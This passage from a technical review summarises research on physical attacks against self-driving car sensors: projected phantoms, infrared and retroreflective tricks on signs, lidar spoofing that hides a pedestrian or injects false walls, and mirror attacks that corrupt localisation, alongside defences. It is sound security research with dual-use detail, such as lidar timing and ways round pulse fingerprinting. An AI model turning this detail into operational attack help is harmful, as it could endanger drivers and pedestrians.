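The formulas also show why the idea is hard to use on a real road. The painting's length and width both grow without limit as h approaches H, so a painting on flat ground can only depict something lower than the camera. With a camera 1.4 metres above the road, depicting an object 1 metre high and 1.8 metres wide at a distance of 8 metres would take a painting 20 metres long and more than 6 metres wide at the far end, which is wider than almost all lanes.

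Shuvo and Hossain tested the illusion only in CARLA, a driving simulator. They chose the picture's dimensions using the YOLOv2 detector, then tested the illusion on four others. At each metre of distance, they recorded the share of frames in which the illusion fooled the detector. Averaged over distances from 3 to 9 metres, this success rate was 71% in sunny or cloudy weather, 56% in rain, 62% in the evening and 63% at night. It varied more between detectors, from 71% on Faster R-CNN to 27% on RetinaNet. The success rates above 90% that the paper emphasises occurred only in part of the 3 to 9 metre range.

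The paper argues that the car has no time for a safe manoeuvre because the illusion takes effect within about 10 metres. But the road is empty, and a car that does nothing drives over the paint. The danger is sudden braking with traffic close behind. At 50 mph the illusion lasts 0.18 seconds by the paper's estimate, or three to four images at twenty a second. A tracker that waits for several images to agree might not confirm the object before the illusion ends.

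The paper also simulates a network of cars that warn each other by radio. False emergency messages from one deceived car increased the maximum age of the other cars' safety information by 68% to 89%. The simulation assumes that the deceived car broadcasts the warning without further checks.

### A small robot and newer cars

In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) tested the idea on hardware by projecting false lane lines in front of a small research robot that follows a track at one to two metres per second. Each of the ten runs had five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds with the projection. The steering command differed from its normal value by 0.274 on average, compared with 0.018 in runs without an attack. The robot's computing load did not rise, so a monitor that looks for unusual processor activity would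 miss the attack.

The roughly fifteenfold increase applies to a steering command, and Nguyen and colleagues did not measure how far the robot strayed from its course. The robot's only sensor is a camera, and a single network converts each image directly into a point to steer towards. Nothing in this design could have corrected the error, whereas even the simplest production car compares successive images.

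No one appears to have published a repeat of the projector or billboard tests on a car sold since 2023. The closest evidence on signs is indirect and comes from Ma and colleagues, whose posters led two production cars to display false signs. Some cars therefore still accept a flat picture as a sign, although the pictures on these posters had been optimised.

The nearest test for obstacles is informal and covers the opposite illusion, in which a picture hides a real object. In 2025 a YouTuber, Kyle Paul, drove two Teslas using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's most advanced driver assistant, towards a wall printed with a photograph of the road continuing behind it. PetaPixel's *YouTuber Tests Whether Tesla Cybertruck is Fooled by Giant Photo of a Road* (2025) reports that a 2022 Model Y failed to detect the wall in every run, so Paul had to brake hard. A 2025 Cybertruck detected it and stopped.

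According to InsideEVs, the Model Y had Tesla's hardware 3 and version 12.5 of the software, while the Cybertruck had hardware 4 and version 13. Sharper cameras or better software could explain the different results, as could the shape of the vehicle, which changes the camera's height and view. The Cybertruck's stop is consistent with software that estimates depth from motion. As a car approaches a printed wall, the whole picture grows at the same rate, whereas on a real road the nearby surface moves through the image much faster than the horizon. The same clue should expose a pedestrian projected flat onto the tarmac, but one stop in front of a wall doesn't establish that the Cybertruck would ignore a phantom.

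## Light patterns that cameras register and drivers do not see

Anyone at the roadside can see a projected pedestrian. Other attacks use light that a camera records but a person at the same spot either does not see or does not find strange.

### Where a camera and an eye differ

The eye responds to wavelengths up to roughly 760 nanometres, while the silicon in a typical image sensor also responds to near-infrared light, up to about 1,000 nanometres. Each pixel measures only how much light arrives, so the sensor records colour through tiny red, green and blue filters. These let some infrared light through, so an infrared lamp appears as a purple, magenta or orange glow, depending on the sensor. Most cameras have an extra filter that blocks infrared light because it distorts the colours, but some car cameras omit it to collect more light at night.

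Most car cameras expose an image one row of pixels at a time, which is called a rolling shutter. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, used a camera in which each of the 1,088 rows starts 30 millionths of a second after the row above, so one image takes about a thirtieth of a second. If a lamp changes colour several times in that period, different rows record different colours and the image has horizontal stripes. A person sees a steady light if the flicker is faster than about 50 to 90 cycles a second.

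Retroreflective material returns light towards its source instead of scattering it. Road signs use it so that they look bright in headlights. A patch that matches the sign's colour but has a different retroreflective strength is hard to notice by day and stands out in headlights at night. Drivers sit close enough to their headlights to see the returned light too, though they may not think the bright patch odd.

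### Stripes from a flickering lamp

Guo and colleagues lit a stop sign with a flickering lamp and drove towards it at about 10 km/h in ordinary daylight. They used the camera from the reference design of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving platform, but their own sign classifier. The flicker appeared as stripes in the camera image. The detector still found the sign, but the stripes changed the label the classifier gave it.

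The stripes are hard to keep still because the sign moves and grows in the image as the car approaches. Without compensation for this, the classifier misread the sign in 54.5% of frames on average, but the wrong label kept changing. Adjusting the lamp's timing as the car approached raised the average to 81.5% with white-box access to the classifier and 73.4% without it. A second version produced one chosen label, "priority road", in about 83% of frames, but it needed a sensor attached to the victim's car. It was weaker at long range, because a distant sign covers few image rows and the stripes blur together.

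### Infrared laser spots on signs

In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) shone an infrared laser at a sign. The sign's slightly rough surface scatters the beam, and the scattered waves interfere with one another, so the camera records a spot of bright and dark grains called speckle. Because the spot is visible to the camera from many angles, the attacker doesn't have to track the moving car, as someone aiming a laser at a lidar does.

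The team photographed such spots, added them digitally to pictures of signs, and searched for the spot that most reduced a network's confidence in the correct answer. The search needs the network's scores but not its parameters. In indoor tests with a real laser and real signs three metres away, the optimised spots fooled every network in every trial. Randomly placed spots fooled the networks in at most 20% of trials on the stop sign, but in 10% to 100% on the speed limit sign, so an attacker might succeed on the speed limit sign without optimising the spot.

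For the outdoor test, the team put the camera in a car that covered the last 12 metres to the sign at 5 to 13 km/h. Classifiers given the cropped sign from each frame misread the speed limit sign in 99% to 100% of frames and the stop sign in 80% to 100%. The daytime runs took place in dim light of about 980 lux, with the laser only 1.5 metres from the sign. Sato and colleagues did not test the attack in strong sunshine, where they expect it would require a hazardous laser.

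The stop sign was harder to attack because the reddish or purple speckle has little contrast with a red surface. Indoors, the success rate of the stop sign attack fell sharply once the light exceeded 230 lux, while the speed limit attack worked at every level tested. Spots on the stop sign also fooled other networks in only one of six pairings, compared with all six for the speed limit sign. Against the YOLOv3 detector, a spot computed for six metres hid the stop sign every time at that distance, but never at four, five or seven metres.

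A single spot of light can cause a misclassification but gives the attacker little control over which wrong label results. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) projected more detailed infrared patterns, which let them choose that label. They report success rates of up to 100%, including in tests from a car moving at up to 30 km/h.

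### Patches that light up in headlights

Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2024), in the short work-in-progress paper *WIP*, put red retroreflective patches on a stop sign and photographed it at night under a headlight. They tested YOLOv3-tiny, a small general-purpose detector, on 20 photographs from each position. The detector missed the patched sign in 50% of photographs at three metres, 90% at five and 50% at seven. It also missed the clean sign in 15% of photographs at five metres and 45% at seven, so the patches made almost no difference at seven metres.

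The group's second study, *Trapped by Their Own Light* (2025), is much stronger. Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues modelled how real materials reflect headlight colours and used the model to choose the position and size of each patch. They then filmed the signs from a car moving at up to 25 km/h, starting 50 metres away. Two research models, a detector and a classifier, failed on a 65 mph sign in at least 96% of frames at every distance. On the stop sign they failed in 87% to 100% of frames beyond 35 metres, but in only 28% to 78% between 15 and 20 metres. At that closer range, a car would have several chances to read the stop sign and, at 25 mph, could still stop in time.

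The team also tested complete sign recognition systems in two 2024 cars, a Toyota Yaris and a Nissan Note. It drove each car towards a Japanese 30 km/h sign 20 times at 5 km/h and recorded what the dashboard displayed. The Yaris recognised the clean sign in 19 runs and the patched one in 8, while the Note recognised them in 18 and 5 runs respectively. In the examples the team shows, the Yaris kept displaying the previous limit of 50 km/h and the Note displayed 60.

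These results are far better than those of the older stickers that Wang and colleagues tested, none of which hid a speed limit sign from any car. Tsuruoka and colleagues credit the material, which returns light to the car throughout the approach and so can work even against a car that remembers signs. But the two studies used different cars and signs, and Tsuruoka and colleagues compared the patched sign only with a clean one. Their test therefore doesn't show whether the computed position mattered or whether any bright patch on the digits would have worked.

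Ambient light is the main limit on these attacks. The stop sign patch worked only below about 900 lux, a level reached about 20 minutes before sunset, while the speed limit patch worked in over 90% of images at up to 4,000 lux. It can also be dark enough for the attacks in rain or tunnels.

As a defence, the team put a polarising filter on the headlight and another, turned by 90 degrees, on the camera. Light from the patch keeps its polarisation, so the second filter blocks it, while light that the sign scatters loses its polarisation and partly passes through. At 15 metres, this eliminated the attack on the stop sign and cut its success rate on the speed limit sign to 0% for the detector and 25% for the classifier. However, a filter on every headlight would reduce the light, and real signs are retroreflective too, so the signs might become too dark at longer distances.

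### An infrared display in front of the sign

In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) built a persistence-of-vision display, a fast-spinning arm with lamps on it. Visible versions draw advertisements in the air because the eye merges the moving lights into a picture. This one uses infrared lamps, so people see no picture, but a camera without an infrared-blocking filter records a glowing disc. The camera captures the whole disc only if its exposure lasts at least one turn of the arm, and exposures in bright daylight are too short. With an exposure of a thousandth of a second, the arm would have to turn a thousand times a second.

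The team placed the display in front of real signs and filmed them from 5 to 20 metres away with one unfiltered test camera. It ran the images through 12 networks but did not test a complete car. The table gives the share of frames that each of seven networks misread in the indoor tests. These networks were trained on German signs, and the 30-centimetre display showed a full disc. The team had used only the first two networks to choose the display's position.

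| Network | Stop, 5 m | Stop, 10 m | Stop, 20 m | 30 km/h, 5 m | 30 km/h, 10 m | 30 km/h, 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3% | 77% | 56% |
| ConvNeXt small | 41% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 84% | 100% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| VGG-16 | 0% | 1% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| ViT-32 | 0% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
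| ConvNeXt base | 0% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The stop sign was harder to attack than the speed limit sign only when the attack had to transfer to the five networks not used to choose the position. At five metres, none of the five misread the stop sign, while four of them almost always misread the speed limit sign. For the two networks used to choose the position, the stop sign was easier to attack.

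Kühr and colleagues do not explain the difference, but they note that the display covers a large part of the speed limit sign. At the usual German sizes, it would cover about a quarter of that sign and a tenth of a stop sign. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because a 20-centimetre display on the speed limit sign fooled the first two networks at five metres in at least 98% of frames. The poor contrast that protected the stop sign from lasers does not fully explain the difference either. Infrared light appears magenta in this camera, and in a separate test with visible colours, a magenta disc on the stop sign always worked, while a red one failed at five metres.

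The most common wrong answer was "No Vehicles", which on German roads is a white disc with a red border. A bright disc in the middle of a red-edged sign looks much like that, especially from far away, where the remaining letters or digits blur. This may help explain the distance effect. The networks may be making an understandable mistake about an image that no person at the scene would see.

In a moving test in an indoor car park, the speed limit sign carried a smaller display, and a car approached it five times at up to 10 km/h. The share of misread frames ranged from 23% to 98%, depending on the network and the run. A car that stores the signs it reads would probably have read the real limit at some point, but it might also have stored the wrong one.

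### What an infrared filter can and cannot do

Kühr and colleagues used the same sensor to photograph their display with and without an infrared filter. The two networks they checked misread every image taken without the filter and none taken with it. A filter removes the infrared light before any network processes the image, so its effect doesn't depend on the pattern or the model. But it would not stop the flickering lamp or the headlight patches, which use visible light.

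Manufacturers seldom disclose which production cars have such a filter, according to Sato and colleagues, who believe that the Tesla Model 3 has none. They base this on *I Can See the Light* (2021), an earlier study of infrared attacks that included tests on a Tesla. Zimmer and colleagues also name systems from Mobileye and Mercedes as sensitive to infrared, and reported their findings to all three companies. These examples do not show how many cars on the road lack a filter, and a carmaker can change its cameras from one model year to the next.

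Leaving out the infrared-blocking filter saves money and helps the camera see in the dark, including lane markings. Some night-vision systems light the road with infrared lamps and cannot use the filter, because it would block the reflected light they need. Many security cameras move the filter aside at dusk, but on a car this would protect only by day, when infrared attacks are weakest.

Software can look for traces of infrared light instead. A detector by Sato and colleagues searches for speckle in suspicious colours. It found 92% of attacks at night but also flagged 6.7% of clean images, too many for a car that passes signs all day. A method by Kühr and colleagues looks for the colour fringe around an overexposed disc. It raised only two false alarms in about 27,000 clean images, but its detection rate ranged from 55% to 99% between tests, and it has to be adapted to each sensor.

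PatchCleanser, a defence with mathematical guarantees, covers different parts of an image in turn and checks whether the network's classification changes. Sato and colleagues found that it works badly on signs, because covering one digit of a speed limit removes information needed to read the sign.

### What an observer would write down

If someone points an infrared laser at a stop sign at dusk, a person standing beside it would still describe a dry road, a clear sky, lit street lamps and a clean, unobstructed sign. A standard light measurement would not reveal the laser either. Illumination is usually measured in lux, which weights each wavelength by the eye's sensitivity, so infrared light adds practically nothing to the reading.

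Two cars can also pass this sign at the same moment and capture different images, because only one has an infrared filter. To tell the two cases apart, a description would have to include the infrared light in the scene and the camera's response to it.

The other attacks are visible but don't stand out. The flickering lamp looks like an ordinary light, and the spinning display is nearly transparent, though someone close to the sign could notice it. Tsuruoka and colleagues asked 50 people to rate how unnatural signs looked in pictures, on a scale from 1 to 5. Clean signs averaged 1.81, and signs with retroreflective patches mostly scored between 1.71 and 2.29, even at night with the patch shining. Older sticker attacks scored between 3.69 and 4.19.

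Anyone looking at the camera's images would immediately notice a magenta disc or coloured stripes. Cars do not normally show these images to the driver, so the evidence would be found only if the car had saved them and someone checked.

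## Lidar spoofing with lasers and mirrors

Darkness and flat pictures of pedestrians do not mislead a lidar, but its receiver records when light arrives without identifying the source.

The distance to a point follows from the delay of the echo:

d = c·t / 2

Here t is the time between pulse and echo, and c is the speed of light, about 30 centimetres per nanosecond. The product is divided by two because the light travels there and back. An echo after 133 nanoseconds corresponds to a distance of 20 metres, and an error of one nanosecond shifts the point by 15 centimetres. The lidar gives the point the direction in which it was measuring at that moment. An attacker who gets light into the receiver at the right time can therefore choose a false point's distance and, within limits, its direction.

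### Adding and removing objects

The simplest laser attack records a lidar's pulse and sends a copy back. The copy can't arrive earlier than a real echo from the device's position, so the false point appears at least as far away as the device. To put a false obstacle between the device and the car, the attacker has to fire before the lidar's pulse arrives. If the device is 30 metres from the lidar and the false point should appear at 20 metres, the light has to reach the lidar 133 nanoseconds after the lidar fires. The light takes 100 nanoseconds to get there, so the device must fire 33 nanoseconds after the lidar does, 67 nanoseconds before the lidar's pulse reaches it.

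This is possible only if the attacker can predict the pulse. Many older lidars fire in a fixed order at fixed intervals, so an attacker who detects some of the pulses can work out the rest of the pattern and time each false echo to fit it. Researchers call this synchronisation. A laser injection attack needs it because hundreds of false points have to line up as a wall or a car.

A removal attack can also use synchronisation, by giving every point on a real object a false distance that is either very large or so small that the lidar discards it. A high-frequency removal attack needs no knowledge of the scan. The attacker's laser fires much faster than the lidar, so almost every measurement picks up at least one false pulse. If the false pulse is stronger than the real echo, the lidar reports a more or less random distance. The points that would have outlined a pedestrian are then scattered,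 and the object detector finds no shape to recognise.

Software should be able to detect a region of random points. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), suggest testing the point cloud for disorder and having the car respond cautiously, for example by slowing down. Recovering the real scene is much harder. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), the point cloud retains no structure that software could use to do this. The paper instead uses the full waveform, the complete record of the light received after each pulse, which most commercial lidars do not output.

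### Timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting

Timing randomisation, one of two features of newer lidars that hinder these attacks, varies the moment of each pulse unpredictably. If the variation covered 100 nanoseconds, the points of a false wall would spread over 15 metres of depth. Randomisation largely defeats laser injection, which depends on predicting when pulses will fire, but it does little against high-frequency removal. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar, also reports that the new features make it difficult to inject chosen shapes.

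Pulse fingerprinting checks whether an echo comes from one of the lidar's own pulses. Manufacturers do not publish the details, but Sato and colleagues measured two models that send a pair of pulses for each distance measurement, with a changing time gap between them. The lidar apparently accepts an echo only if the gap matches. This hinders removal as well as injection, because few pulses in the attacker's stream are separated by the right gap.

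If the attacker's pulses arrive every A nanoseconds and the lidar tolerates an error of T nanoseconds, the chance of a match is roughly T/A, and once A is smaller than T, a match is certain. Firing faster should therefore help the attacker, but it also overheats and weakens the laser, and the real echoes are then stronger than the attacker's pulses. Sato and colleagues reduced the overheating by firing only while the lidar was scanning the object they wanted to hide. For this adaptive attack, the attacker must know roughly where the lidar is in its scan, but needs far less precision than for injection.

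In indoor tests on two fingerprinting lidars, the ordinary high-frequency attack removed at most about 20% of the points in the target area. The adaptive attack removed 96% on one model and 100% on the other. A third model's fingerprinting was so lenient that the ordinary attack removed all the points, so a data sheet that lists the feature gives little indication of how well it protects.

Manufacturers introduced both features to stop lidars on nearby cars from interfering with each other. Fingerprinting works against this interference because a neighbouring lidar fires at an ordinary rate and seldom matches the gap by chance. An attacker, however, can flood the receiver with pulses until some of them match. A more complex fingerprint would be harder to beat, but it would need more pulses per measurement. Doubling the pulses doubles the emitted laser power, which eye safety limits, and using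 power for the fingerprint shortens the lidar's range.

### From one metre to a hundred

In 2015, Petit and colleagues replayed a lidar's recorded signals to it from a metre away. Two years later, Shin and colleagues sent fake signals to a Velodyne VLP-16, a small spinning lidar. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) also credits Shin's group with early proposals for sending pulses in random directions and randomising their waveforms. In 2019, a third group found it hard to turn false points into a false object, because the neural network that detects objects also had to classify them as one. The group still reported a success rate of 75%.

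Attackers could inject more false points as their equipment improved. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) could reliably inject up to 200 into the VLP-16, and a later attack described in *Navigating Threats* could inject thousands. But the lidars in these tests were close to the attacker and mostly stationary. In the comparison by Sato and colleagues, no earlier physical attack worked from more than 15 metres away or on a car approaching at more than 5 km/h. One team attacked a moving car by driving next to it at the same speed, which kept the target almost still relative to the attacker.

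In 2024, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues compared older and newer lidars and showed that synchronised injection fails on models with timing randomisation. They also developed the high-frequency removal attack, which hid five cars from a detector but succeeded only about 2% of the time against fingerprinting. The 2025 study, by some of the same researchers, aimed to raise that success rate and to attack a car at road speed.

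### A pedestrian hidden from a car at 60 km/h

At 100 metres, an aiming error of one degree puts the laser 1.7 metres off target. A lidar is easier to aim at because it constantly emits infrared pulses, which an infrared camera can pick up from much farther away than an ordinary camera can recognise the sensor. The team's system followed a lidar on the roof of an approaching car from about 110 metres.

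The test took place on a private road. A pedestrian stood two metres to the side of the lane, ten metres from the attack device. A person drove the car towards them at six speeds between 10 and 60 km/h, four times at each speed, and the team ran an object detector on the lidar data. The team attacked a Livox Horizon, a newer lidar, with the ordinary high-frequency method, and a Hesai AT128, which has fingerprinting, with the adaptive attack.

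The study counts an attack as successful whenever the detector missed the pedestrian. Detectors also miss pedestrians when there is no attack, so the table shows the miss rates with and without an attack side by side. The rates with an attack are for 60 km/h, and the others come from the study's separate test runs.

| Distance to the pedestrian | Horizon: missed without attack | Horizon: missed under attack | AT128: missed without attack | AT128: missed under attack |
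|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

With the Horizon, the detector always found the pedestrian between 10 and 40 metres when there was no attack. Under attack, it missed the pedestrian in at least 96% of scans until the car was 20 metres away, and the attack did not weaken at higher speeds. But each figure comes from only a few scans. At ten scans a second, the lidar on a car at 60 km/h makes about six scans in ten metres, or 24 over four runs, so 96% probably means that the detector found the pedestrian in one scan out of 24.

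Against the AT128, the attack clearly worked beyond 50 metres, where the detector went from finding the pedestrian in every scan to finding the pedestrian in none. At 20 to 30 metres, the attack seems to have contributed almost nothing. Its success rate was 50%, but the detector missed the pedestrian in 51% of scans even without the attack. If the attack had worked in even half of the scans, and the detector had missed the pedestrian in half of the rest, the rate would have been about 75%. Chance in a few scans does not explain the result, because the other five speeds gave rates of 40% to 50% at this distance. Sato and colleagues say that their device often failed to pick up the lidar's pulses and therefore did not fire.

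At all six speeds, the detector missed the pedestrian within 10 metres less often under attack than without it. The runs with and without the attack may have differed in other ways, so the close-range figures are unreliable. The frequent misses without an attack may have to do with the detector. The Horizon ran its manufacturer's own detector, while the AT128 ran one from Baidu's Apollo platform. A detector that worked better at close range would give a fairer test of the attack.

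The attack would also affect braking differently on the two lidars. Sato and colleagues put the braking distance at 60 km/h at 20 metres, excluding reaction time. On the Horizon, the pedestrian stayed hidden until the car was too close to stop. On the AT128, detections began to return between 30 and 40 metres, and a car that reacted within 0.6 seconds of passing the 30-metre mark could still stop in time. The attack would have removed the early warning, and whether the car hit the pedestrian would depend on how many detections its tracker needs before it reports one.

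The team also injected a false wall into an older lidar, the Velodyne VLP-32c, on a car moving at 60 km/h. The lidar registered about 1,000 false points on average when the car was 20 to 30 metres from the wall, and fewer at other distances. An injection attack could cause hard braking even if it lasted only a few scans, whereas a removal attack has to hide the object in almost every scan. But the injection relied on the VLP-32c's fixed scan pattern, which lidars with timing randomisation do not have.

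### A driverless vehicle at low speed

No software was driving in the 60 km/h tests, so Sato and colleagues tested how a complete system reacts using a small automated vehicle controlled by Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. The vehicle's only lidar was a VLP-32c, and the software detected objects by grouping nearby points into clusters, without a neural network.

In the removal test, the vehicle drove at 5 km/h towards an inflatable mock-up of an SUV. It stopped seven metres short without the attack, but under attack it did not detect the mock-up and drove into it. In the injection test, the vehicle drove at 15 km/h and stopped in front of a false wall for as long as the attack continued. The researchers do not say how many runs they made, so the tests do not show how often such failures happen.

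These tests were limited to night-time runs on a private road, at low speeds chosen to protect the vehicle and the site, with an older lidar that has neither of the protective features. The slow speed made aiming much easier, but the attacker had to keep the mock-up hidden almost until contact, because a vehicle with good brakes needs well under a metre to stop at 5 km/h.

Sato and colleagues think the crash is very likely feasible at higher speeds because the removal attack worked at 60 km/h. This inference combines two tests that used different lidars and detectors. It is reasonable for a vehicle that relies on one unprotected lidar, but much weaker for a robotaxi with several, because companies may use undisclosed safeguards. The researchers point out that each area around a car is probably covered by only one of its lidars, which would reduce the benefit of having several. Before publication,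 they informed five lidar suppliers and eight driving companies, and one carmaker asked for more time to investigate.

### False walls and the car's position

Many automated vehicles also use lidar to work out where they are. In simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), the software compares each scan with earlier ones, pairs up nearby points, and calculates the vehicle movement that would bring the points in each pair closest together. This works because most of the surroundings stand still.

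A false object that moves breaks this assumption. In the simplest version of the calculation, which finds the average shift between the pairs, the error in each scan is

error = f × δ

where f is the share of points that are false and δ is how far they move between scans. If 20% of the points belong to a false wall that moves half a metre per scan, the estimated position is off by 10 centimetres after one scan and by a metre after ten. Real systems give poor matches less weight and discard pairs that are too far apart, so an attacker has to keep the movement below that limit.

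*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack based on this principle. Earlier attacks injected a curved wall at a fixed distance, which worked mainly in places with few buildings or other landmarks. The new attack moves the wall back and forth and makes it flat or cornered, so that the false points all push the position estimate in a similar direction. The team simulated it at 100 positions along each of three routes and counted a success if the estimated position was off by at least three metres. Averaged over three SLAM programs, the success rate rose from 22.8% with the fixed wall to 87.2%. Three metres is a strict threshold, since much smaller drifts in the dirty-patch tests were enough to take a car out of its lane.

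The team also reports a success rate of nearly 100% in a real indoor test. The researchers recorded data from a VLP-16 under attack and then ran each SLAM program 100 times on each recording with different random settings. The rate therefore measures how consistently the programs fail on those recordings, not how often the attack would work if someone repeated it in other places.

The attack needs synchronisation, and Nagata and colleagues acknowledge that newer lidars with timing randomisation or fingerprinting may limit it. For vehicles with older sensors, they propose a defence that compares the movement estimated from the lidar with the movement measured by inertial sensors, which register acceleration and rotation and do not depend on light. If the two disagree too much, the vehicle ignores the lidar for positioning and relies on the inertial sensors until the attack ends. In simulation,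 96% of the alarms were correct, and the system caught 97% of the attacks. But inertial estimates drift, so the vehicle can't rely on them for long, and the team found it hard to choose settings for an unfamiliar route.

### Mirrors at the roadside

A mirror attack uses the lidar's own pulses, so neither randomisation nor fingerprinting can reject them. The pulse travels to the mirror, on to some real object, and back along the same path. Because the lidar assumes a straight path, it reports

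d = distance to the mirror + distance from the mirror to the object

in the direction of the mirror. If the mirror is 6 metres away and the object is 4 metres from the mirror, the lidar registers a point 10 metres away, behind the mirror. Many such points form a copy of the real object in a place where nothing stands. A mirror can also hide an object by deflecting the pulses that would have hit it. Engineers have long known about these effects from ordinary mirrors and windows, which disturb the maps that robots make indoors.

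In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), Yahia, Alla and colleagues tested both effects on a Kia Soul with a 128-channel lidar on the roof. To hide a traffic cone four metres ahead of the parked car, they put a 60 by 40 centimetre mirror in front of it. The cone disappeared from the point cloud at every mirror angle they tried, and the car's map showed the spot as free. The team did not let the car drive towards the hidden cone, so this result concerns perception alone. The mirror also stood in the car's path, so the car would have hit it before reaching the cone.

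In the tests with added objects, the team placed mirrors at the corner of a junction, and the car approached at 8 km/h. With two mirror tiles, the software detected an unknown object. With four, it reported a car with 65% confidence, and with six, 74%. When the Autoware driving system controlled the Kia, the car stopped for the false object. Depending on the mirrors' angle, the object appeared well before the turn or only a few metres away, and in the second case the car braked abruptly.

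According to Yahia and colleagues, the planner stopped the car in "every successful attack", which doesn't indicate how many attempts failed. All tests took place in clear, dry weather at the speed limit of a car park. To study the consequences at higher speeds, they used the CARLA simulator, where the attacked car braked from 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second and the car behind ran into it. The simulation added a cluster of points to the lidar data using a formula fitted to the car-park tests, so it shows what could happen if the false object looked the same in ordinary traffic as it did in the car park.

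Moving mirrors can also corrupt a vehicle's estimate of its own position, even if its lidar resists laser attacks. In *MirrorDrift*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) mounted an AT128, the fingerprinting lidar from the pedestrian test, on an electric wheelchair and drove it along an outdoor route. Someone swung a full-length mirror by hand beside the route. The mirror's false points moved from scan to scan independently of the wheelchair, much like the moving wall in the laser attack. Three SLAM programs had position errors of 3.5, 4.8 and 6.0 metres.

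In simulation, the mirror's reflected points caused most of the error. When the team simulated only the gap where the mirror blocks the view, the average error was 0.13 to 0.24 metres, little different from the error without a mirror. When it simulated only the reflected points, the error was 2.2 to 3.3 metres. The errors with the real lidar were larger still. Nagata and colleagues think this is because the AT128 has a finer resolution and a narrower field of view than the simulated lidar, so the mirror filled a larger share of the points. A lidar with better resolution can therefore be easier to mislead with a mirror.

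The attack has practical limits. Choosing the mirror's position carefully barely helped once the mirror was more than three metres from the vehicle's path. The attacker also has to know the route in advance, and the team moved the mirror by hand because wind disturbed a motorised version. The tested programs did not use satellite positioning or a stored map. Nagata and colleagues suggest adding sensors, such as satellite receivers and wheel sensors, as a countermeasure.

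### Software that recognises reflections

In November 2026, several of the researchers behind the Kia tests published a defence against added objects. Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorGuard*, filter the point cloud before any other software uses it. The filter looks for flat, upright surfaces that could be mirrors and then applies three physical rules to the points behind them:

- A reflected point always lies in a direction that passes through the surface of the mirror.
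- The mirror is opaque, so a point measured straight through it must be a reflection.
- The light hits the mirror twice and loses some of its strength each time. If the mirror reflects a share ρ of the light, a share ρ² remains. In the recordings, the false objects had only 14% to 17% of the brightness of their surroundings.

The filter deletes the points only if a suspicious structure persists over several scans. In a comparison, two existing checks for injected laser points missed all 191 false objects, because they look for traces that a real reflection does not leave.

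Bouferroum and colleagues tested the filter on nine recordings from the earlier mirror experiments. It removed 96.3% of the points belonging to the false objects, and 98.3% of the points it removed were reflections. It deleted 483 of the 22.9 million other points. Five machine-learning models trained on the same recordings did worse overall. When trained only on simulated data, they deleted far more real points than false ones. The filter contains no trained model, so it does not depend on having seen similar examples.

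They tested the effect on driving only in simulation. Autoware stopped for the false object in all 20 drives without the filter and in none of the 20 with it. The stops were shorter than the Kia experiment might suggest. At one mirror angle, the car halted for a median of 0.88 seconds and then drove on, because the visible part of the false object shrank as the car came closer and the software dropped it. Even so, in all five drives that included a following car, that car took 1.75 seconds to react and hit the car in front.

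The filter delays points in the direction of a suspected mirror, which reach the driving software about 0.73 seconds after the scan, compared with 0.13 seconds for the rest. Points from a real pedestrian in that direction would also arrive late, and a car at 20 km/h covers four metres in 0.73 seconds. On the recordings, the delay affected about 5% of the points.

Deleting points could also hide real objects, and an attacker might try to provoke this. When Bouferroum and colleagues simulated a pedestrian standing next to the false object, the filter removed at most 7.2% of the pedestrian's points. Clear glass is a harder case because a lidar can measure a real person through a window, which the second rule does not allow for. The filter would then have to rely on its other checks, such as brightness, although glass also weakens the light. In two recordings of ordinary city driving, the filter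 deleted no object points from the road ahead, but the recordings contain only 459 scans, less than a minute at ten scans a second.

An attacker who knows the filter could use a brighter object to get round the brightness rule. When the team doubled the brightness of the false objects, the filter still removed 89% of their points in the recordings and 82% in simulation. A version without the brightness rule removes about 89% in the recordings, however bright the object is. The filter can also struggle at higher speeds, because the car makes fewer scans before it passes the mirror. At 35 km/h, the simulated false object sometimes appeared in only three scans, and the filter needs four, although Autoware's own tracker barely registered the object either.

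The filter does not cover mirrors that hide objects, so it would not have revealed the hidden traffic cone. It also does not cover curved or moving mirrors, such as the swinging one that misled the wheelchair.

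## From a false detection to a wrong manoeuvre

A wrong output from one sensor or network changes how the car moves only if the error also gets through the software that combines sensor data, tracks objects over time and plans the path. Even then, emergency braking or a person may correct it. Zhang and colleagues drew this route as a graph for each attack in their 2025 survey. The nodes are errors, such as a lidar detection of a vehicle that does not exist, and each link is labelled with the condition under which one error leads to the next.

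Two experts drew each graph separately and then settled their differences. Fifteen researchers also checked graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% of them rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six points, but only 53% were satisfied with how the graphs handle uncertainty. The conditions are therefore expert judgements about what an attack needs, not measured probabilities. The table summarises them for two chains.

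| Link | False obstacle leads to hard braking | Missing obstacle leads to a collision |
|---|---|---|
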